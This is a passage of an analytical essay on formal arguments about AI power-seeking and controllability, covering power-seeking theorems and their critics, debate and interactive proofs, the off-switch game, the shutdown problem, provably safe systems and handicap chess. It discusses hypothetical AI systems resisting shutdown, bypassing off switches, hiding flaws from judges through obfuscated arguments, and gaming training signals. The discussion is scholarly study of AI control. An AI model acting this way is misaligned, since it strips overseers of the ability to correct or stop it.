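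Turner himself became much more critical of this line of work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the original theorem, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In training, rewards are a signal for adjusting the network, which may never come to pursue them. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, but he sees no good evidence that future language models would be an existential risk without being prompted towards such a task.

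### From "useful" to "catastrophic"

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed critique of the step from these arguments to disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
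- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom states the first two and treats the second as following from the first. Thorstad denies that it follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The step to catastrophe is even larger. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, which most would find unappealing even if they could have it.

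The distinction is useful, and anyone who argues for catastrophe has to address it. But Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because his values count against it, and the worry about AI is that it might lack such values or hold them too weakly. The example therefore shifts the dispute to what values an AI would have.

Thorstad addresses that question through what he calls the argument from misalignment. This argument, part of a longer chain of premises due to Carlsmith, holds that people will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or want something else so much that it outweighed their disempowerment.

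Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks more capable ones, trained on a broad range of material, are less likely to make such mistakes. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer sooner. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

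The answer is decent evidence that language models won't misread instructions as crudely as Russell's machine does. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in pursuit of a goal. The agent Li and colleagues tested often acknowledged a restriction and then broke it. Thorstad seems right, though, that we need a further argument about scale to conclude from small failures in training that it will fail catastrophically.

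### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Power-seeking theorems might supply that argument, but Thorstad thinks they fail in three ways.

He calls one problem "premise shifting". Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek to disempower humanity. They only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They formally define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales can seek power in this sense.

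This criticism of the argument for catastrophe seems correct, but it matters less for whether AI can be controlled. An AI that resists being switched off is to that extent out of control, even if its goal is good.

Another problem is that developers may have an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the four-outcome example, suppose Dreamland has nine states and the agent can settle in any of them. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so with independent random rewards the AI goes there with probability 3/4.

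The figure of 3/4 depends on how the modeller divides up the world, and the theorem provides no rule for doing that. One could count the nine states as one because a clever agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, but that is an assumption about what the agent cares about. The agent might also see little difference between the three outcomes available if it stays on. Of Thorstad's objections, this one most seriously undermines attempts to derive probabilities from the theorems.

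Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent's actual goals by rearranging them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if an AI learned to accept shutdown from reasonably good training, that may not have been luck, however many rearrangements of its goals would favour resistance.

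Thorstad's example of the old lady shows that counting the possible goals that favor an action can't replace knowing how an agent acquired its goals. The example doesn't show that training shapes an AI's goals as reliably as Thorstad's upbringing shaped his, and he says this can't be judged from Turner's model because it doesn't include a training process.

### Which biases survive when desires are random

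The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts what Thorstad disputes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about her choices.

He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

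Gallow proves that when an agent chooses between two options and has no further choices to make, random desires are equally likely to favour either option. This is consistent with the 3/4 in the shutdown example, because staying on there lets the AI choose among three outcomes. If chance picked one of the three instead, staying on would be worth the average of their rewards. With rewards spread symmetrically around a common mean, that average is as likely to fall below the reward for shutdown as above it. The probability of staying on would therefore drop from 3/4 to 1/2, even though the number of possible outcomes is the same. The theorems therefore depend on the agent having control over what happens later, not just on there being many possible futures.

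Gallow finds three biases that survive when desires are random:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, provided there are at least three options and her desires follow a normal distribution. In one illustration with three options, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly end up with one of the prizes. If she values the three possible results independently, changing is best only a third of the time.
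- She tends to prefer choices that give her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and doesn't mind waiting, she takes today's with probability 1/10.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. Roulette offers more future choices, so if her desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to prefer playing. A preference for keeping options open can therefore conflict with self-preservation.

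Gallow also notes that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. This is a good reason not to call catastrophe the default outcome, but it isn't especially reassuring. Gallow proves that in a decision with n options, random desires favour any given option with probability at least 1/2^(n − 1), which is 12.5% when there are four. That would be alarming if seizing control were one of only four options, but a real agent has far more, so we can learn very little about it from the bound.

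Clark replies that the incentive to escape human control doesn't depend on how anyone samples desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, both early shutdown and the ongoing possibility of human intervention make success less likely. This holds for an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, whereas theorems about shutdown consider agents that are unsure of their goals. But Clark concedes that Gallow's critique still applies to the size of the effect, and that knowing which way an incentive pushes, without knowing how strongly, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

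### A precise sense in which power is convergent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is true in the original idea. His agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their goals are random in the weak sense that no outcome gets special treatment and any pattern of values is possible, except valuing every outcome equally, which doesn't count as having goals. He represents an agent's position as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability.

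One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries over outcomes and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this definition of power, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could, with some idealisation, get that same lottery by doing nothing.

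Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival mainly because they allow an agent to care about different things. Tarsney's agents value only final outcomes, and he assumes that an agent can reach the same final outcomes by being destroyed as by surviving and doing nothing. Gallow lets an agent care which of these happens, as a person might, and then neither position offers every outcome that the other does. He also points out that having more options can have drawbacks, such as the time it takes to choose or the resentment of those with fewer options. It isn't obvious which model better describes a future AI.

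Tarsney's definitions leave many positions unranked, and he proves that no complete ranking is possible. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Expected value in A | Expected value in B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
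| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one outcome it likes. Predicting which position a random agent would probably choose requires knowing which kind is more common. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so knowing that power is convergent may often be no help in predicting what an agent will choose.

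The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent would be tempted to seek it unless its prospects were already very good or it stood to lose too much by trying. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, he expects instrumental convergence to be much less informative. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore stronger for a single superintelligence far more capable than everyone else than for today's mix of people and AIs.

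### What the mathematics exposed

The theorems did settle one dispute, by showing that an agent can have reason to resist being switched off without an evolved craving for power. The proofs also forced their authors to write down premises that the informal argument had left unstated:

| Premise | What would count against it in a real AI |
|---|---|
| The AI pursues a stable goal across situations | Behaviour that depends on the prompt or the moment, with no consistent aim behind it |
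| Its goal is as likely to be any rearrangement as any other | Training that reliably produces some goals and avoids others |
| Staying on lets it choose among the outcomes | A system that can influence very little after it refuses to stop |
| The states in the model match distinctions the AI cares about | Indifference between outcomes that the modeller counted separately |

No further theorem about random goals can establish these linking assumptions. Researchers can study some of them directly, for instance by measuring how coherently AI systems pursue goals or by testing which goals a training method tends to produce.

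The models also leave open whether an agent that seeks power would take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any one friend's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. The off switch is a clear example, because if people want an AI to stop and it has reason to continue, only one side can get its way. The theorems are therefore more directly relevant to whether an AI would resist being stopped than to whether it would try to take over the world.

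## Proofs that a weaker party can keep control

The power-seeking theorems are about agents that are not designed to accept correction. Other theorems describe cases where the weaker side does well. In some, a slow verifier catches a much more capable liar. In others, an agent has good reason to let people switch it off.

### Catching a much smarter liar

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier should accept the prover's claim if it is true and almost certainly reject it if it is false, however clever the prover is.

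The textbook example uses graphs, which are networks of dots connected by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A chain of four dots and a star with one dot in the middle both have three lines, but no relabelling turns the chain into the star. For huge graphs the comparison can be very laborious. Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power says that two huge graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier can't check this directly. They repeat the following steps:

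1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and the prover can always work out which. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally have come from either, so it carries no information about the coin flip. Even a superintelligence can then only guess, and it is right half the time. A cheating prover passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576.

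The verifier needs only a secret coin and the ability to shuffle, so a smarter party can't always fool a weaker one. But the protocol fails if the prover can see the coin, and it settles only one precisely defined question.

Adi Shamir later showed that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) why this result doesn't carry over directly to AI. The classical methods need the problem written out as a well-defined computation, but whether a legal contract is sound depends partly on human judgment, which nobody can write out. Theorists model such judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. No method with a single prover works for every computation that consults an oracle, because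 if the conclusion depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

### Setting two AIs against each other

Adding a second prover avoids this problem. In a debate, two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. This result still holds when the judge consults an oracle.

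Counting primes shows how debate works. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her for separate counts below 50 and from 50 upwards. The true counts are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 Alice has to lie about at least one half. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about seven halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Numbers of up to n binary digits give 2^n candidates but need only about n halvings. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only about log n checks by the judge, where n is the size of the problem.

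Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They apply in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. This holds in the primes example because Bob can count the primes too. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

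*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of the saving. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules instead. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then has to pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities and she can't show that any particular one is wrong. The paper proves that an honest Bob wins on average using about as much computation as a dishonest Alice.

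The drawback is that Alice loses some debates in which she is right. Suppose her argument needs 100 independent subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. By his estimates, the whole argument has a probability of only 0.99^100, or 37%, and Alice would find it hard to prove that each estimate is off by one percentage point. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one, but a company would notice how many good answers it was rejecting.

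The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

Debate also assumes that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them has an incentive to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues try to avoid both assumptions by returning to a single prover. Their method works when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check, and in one version the number of human judgments needed grows only with 1/ε, however long the contract is.

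They consider robustness a natural requirement, since human judgment is unreliable anyway. That seems right for a long essay, but the requirement suits sabotage poorly, because one hidden flaw in 10,000 lines of code can make a safe program dangerous. The verdict then depends on a single judgment, and a spot check would probably miss the flaw.

### The off-switch game

Detecting lies is little use if people can't then stop the system. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

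*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. He believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice prevents the bad bookings.

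Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds even for a robot that is nearly certain, but its reason to wait gets very small. Neth points out that Rob might also mishear Alice. If he takes "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes" equally often, his numbers give the following:

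| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask first, hearing perfectly | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

A robot that has learned a lot about people would therefore stop deferring to them even if they rarely made mistakes. People sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A superintelligence might see adults much as we see the toddler. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that five statistics determine what the robot does.

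The proofs also depend on other assumptions. Neth argues that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn what people want, because the evidence could mislead it. Clark mentions that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may do better to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files. The AI can see whether the code is of an old or a new type, while only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely:

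| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even an AI that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational user will sometimes bypass the off switch. Giving the user more information can also make the AI defer less.

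In all these games, the AI bypasses people only when it expects them to benefit, which is reassuring if the AI is right about what benefits them. The theorem assumes an agent that aims to serve people, so it shows how an aligned system could remain controllable but gives much less assurance about a system whose training went wrong.

### Why useful agents may care about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks what preferences an agent would need in order to leave a shutdown button alone and still be useful, without assuming that it wants to serve anyone. His first theorem is that, under some seemingly mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. These conditions include the agent thinking at least one step ahead and having no objection to tampering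 with the button in itself.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but his second theorem shows that this is hard to arrange. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of a short run with a long run. If the agent is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and three in a long one, and it prefers four facts to three, then it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. The same reasoning applies to every short run, so the agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. It therefore lacks a preference in at most six pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it cares which run it gets and so cares about the button.

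According to the third theorem, a patient agent, meaning one that will give up something now for more later, will in some cases also sacrifice something now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. Thornley notes that agents generally need patience to be useful.

An agent that breaks one of the theorems' conditions may be safe. Thornley wants to drop completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often break this condition. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't after one offers slightly better pay. Similarly, an agent could have no preference between two runs of different lengths, even if one were slightly improved, while still preferring more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents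 this way in small grid worlds, and the agents did nearly as well as possible given the length of each run.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this approach makes agents less useful. Suppose a run lasts two steps, and the agent can extend it by three and collect more coins. Cullen's agents choose at random between the short and the long run, however many coins the long run offers. This doesn't matter when only people decide how long a system runs, but many ordinary actions, such as recharging a battery, also keep a machine running.

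Thorstad also objects that Thornley's model leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request also tells the agent that people see a danger, which gives it a reason to stop if it cares about the danger. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. But Thornley is worried about agents whose makers failed to give them the right aims, and the dispute is over whether such an agent would care about a request.

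### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach is to make obedience worth more to the agent than anything it could gain by disobeying. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that a safety layer could do this for arbitrarily advanced agents, but only in "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the layer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that the penalty for evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than the rewards for the task, a line that *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes.

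Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. He instead gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. He needs only finite numbers because he caps the reward for the task. If the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points, acting without approval can gain the agent at most 20. Leaving the other goals aside, the agent will therefore always wait if it gets more than 20 points extra for waiting.

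The proof works for a single decision, and small errors in learning the five goals raise the probability of failure only proportionally. The result improves on the off-switch game because it doesn't depend on the agent being unsure what people want. However, the agent has to ask about everything, and good outcomes still depend on a person refusing every action that would do harm.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers only very impatient agents. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount rate. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the weights add up to more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Leaving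 out more patient agents is a serious gap, given Thornley's point about patience. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure multiplies the learning errors by about a billion after ten rounds. Such an agent might behave well for much longer, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

Nayebi's guarantee also stops holding once somebody tampers with the agent. No general method can then determine whether the agent will ever misbehave, because the halting problem is undecidable.

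### Systems that come with a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro proposed the more ambitious idea of letting powerful AI affect the world only through things that people have verified. As with proof-carrying code, people could let an untrusted AI find the proofs, because a short, simple program can check them and even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of something false.

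David Dalrymple and colleagues describe the three parts of such a scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

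Proving things about software used to take a lot of work. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. By 2026 AI agents were writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems in days or weeks, so the work required is a much weaker objection to verification than it was. This should help with containment in particular, because people could verify much more of the software that confines an AI.

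Even if proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply, and it comes with a proof that chlorine will stay below a safe limit. If the specification omits lead, the system can poison people and still meet it. If the proof assumes that the sensors work, it no longer applies to the real system when one of them fails. The seL4 proof likewise assumed that the hardware behaved correctly.

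The critics mainly argue that nobody can yet define harm formally, or model people and societies well enough to predict it. That seems right for an AI that gives advice or runs a company, but less of a problem for a narrow job such as controlling access to a laboratory, where engineers can list most of what matters. An AI could help to write specifications, but people would have to judge whether they captured what was wanted. There is no agreed formal version of "this system will not harm people" to compare them with, whereas mathematicians know what a famous theorem states before anyone proves it.

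### What no intelligence can do

Some limits hold however clever the attacker is. The clearest example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message. One version moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its own secret random number, going back to A after Z. Shifts of 18, 4, 2 and 12 turn STOP into KXQB, and shifts of 14, 23, 8 and 8 turn WAIT into KXQB too. Every four-letter message has exactly one key that produces KXQB, and all keys are equally likely. KXQB is therefore equally likely whichever four-letter message was sent (a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two), so an eavesdropper learns only the message's length.

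The security of a one-time pad doesn't depend on the eavesdropper's computing power, but it does require a truly random key that stays secret and is never reused. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. A superintelligence would presumably go after the key, or the people who hold it.

Everyday ciphers have much shorter keys and a weaker guarantee. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. But nobody has proved that such ciphers are hard to break, and this matters more against a superintelligence, which might be good at finding shortcuts. Similarly, some of the protocols of Chen and colleagues are secure against a cheat with unlimited computing power, while the more efficient ones are secure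 only against a cheat that can't solve certain problems quickly.

Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they double every two days, a forecaster who measures everything a thousand times more precisely can predict about ten doublings, or 20 days, further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster may find better ways to measure but can't remove this limit.

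An AI can still influence what it can't predict. A captain who can't predict next week's waves can still reach port by correcting the ship's course. Chaos would therefore protect people mainly against plans that have to work without later adjustment, and an AI that could watch the results and act again would seldom need such a plan.

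## Chess with missing pieces as a test of whether the smarter side wins

Some people feel that a clever enough opponent will always find a way to win, and others that a big enough head start beats any amount of cleverness. The proofs about weaker parties don't settle this, because they concern idealised agents. Handicap chess can test both intuitions on real players. People can remove pieces from the stronger side before the first move, which lets them vary resources separately from skill, and then count the results. Chess players call this giving odds, so at queen odds the stronger side starts without its queen. By the usual rough count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set without the king comes to 39 points.

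### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The blogger titotal tested this in 2023 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. By titotal's estimate, the human player was rated about 1100 Elo and the chess program, Stockfish 14, about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the human roughly one chance in 1.3 million.

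| Stockfish starts without | Points missing | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 | Lost every one of a few games |
| A rook | 5 | First win after about 50 games, or roughly 2% |
| Both bishops | 6 | Won two games out of four |
| Its queen | 9 | Won nine games out of ten |

The winning method at queen odds was simply to avoid terrible mistakes and swap pieces at every opportunity. The human starts ahead by 39 points to 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50%.

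An extra rook helped the human far less than two extra bishops, though it is nominally worth almost as much. A rook starts in a corner and usually joins the game late, so the human effectively played the opening against Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, most of the advantage had gone.

titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. That is a fair answer to Miles's sentence as he put it. The percentages are much shakier. Two wins in four games are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and nine in ten with anything from about 55% to nearly 100%.

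The result at queen odds is also surprising because titotal, as a child, often lost to their father, who played in local tournaments, even when he gave up his queen. titotal's explanation is that the child was a weak player, and the post quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has long experience of handicap games. Kaufman thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is close to international master level (around 2400), but only about 300 between a 1400 player and an 1100 player. Weak players lose pieces by accident all the time, so one extra piece doesn't protect them for long.

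But winning nine games in ten against an opponent rated 3549 implies a performance rating of about 3900, which would make a queen worth 2,800 points to an 1100 player. Nothing in Kaufman's experience of games between people suggests a figure that large. Part of the explanation may be that the Elo formula is unreliable over such huge gaps, and the rest is that Stockfish was wasting most of its skill.

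### Why the engine played badly

Stockfish chooses the move that would work best against an opponent as good as itself, as readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out in the discussion under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. When it is a queen down, it calculates that every move loses to correct play, and it does not favour moves that a weak player would probably answer badly. One reader who practised endgames against it found that it would run away with its king to delay checkmate by a few moves, which left its other pieces undefended and made the win easy.

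Strong human players complicate the position and wait for a mistake. Readers recalled that the grandmaster Aman Hambleton had reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving away his queen for a pawn at the start of every game. Nobody had prepared Stockfish for this kind of chess, so the experiment gave only a lower limit on the largest handicap a superhuman player can overcome. Several readers suggested building an engine that exploits human error.

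Volunteers have since trained Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, to play with missing pieces. The ordinary version did this badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that its neural network evaluated some positions as if the missing bishops were still on the board. The volunteers retrained the network on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that the new version then played an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each and ten extra seconds per move. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best previous result against grandmasters under such conditions was the engine Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

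Even after retraining, Leela got worse at queen odds if it looked too far ahead. Suppose a move sets a trap in which the natural reply loses at once and only one hard-to-find reply refutes the move. After a short search, Leela predicts the natural reply and sets the trap. But if it searches long enough to find the refutation, it calculates as if the opponent will find it too, and plays a safer move that loses slowly.

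Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the search so that the program stops improving its estimate of the opponent's replies after a set number of looks, while it goes on improving its own moves. In effect it plans against someone who sees less than it does. He tested both methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with the new search |
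|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the new search, Leela's handicap versions gained about 150 Elo points against people online. More search helped only once the program used a realistic model of its opponent.

Some of the improvement does not depend on human weakness. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The amateur's method of swapping pieces relies on the same principle. Similarly, in Go, one LessWrong reader found that KataGo, running on an ordinary home computer, could give the world's best players three or four extra stones and still have an even game.

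### Masters with an extra piece

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played Leela at knight odds in May 2025, with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was better than his peers had managed. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version. Some weeks later Nakamura played 14 games at rook odds and lost by 9.5 to 4.5. The larger handicap raised his score from 12.5% to 32%, less than he had expected.

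In March 2026 Kaufman, who tunes the handicap bots and runs them on his home computers, tried a bigger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes per player, so he allowed one extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at that speed, and only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 at blitz, came out ahead. He won by 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25. Leela was using a network trained for rook odds, so one trained for this handicap might have done better.

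Blitz is the easiest setting for the machine, and a match in Jerusalem in November 2025 was a stricter test. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, prize money, and supervision that ruled out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It scored 71%, a performance rating of about 2321, while moving at blitz speed, with one home computer playing up to 12 of the games at once. Many of the opponents were teenagers or in their early twenties, whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so Leela's true performance may have been higher.

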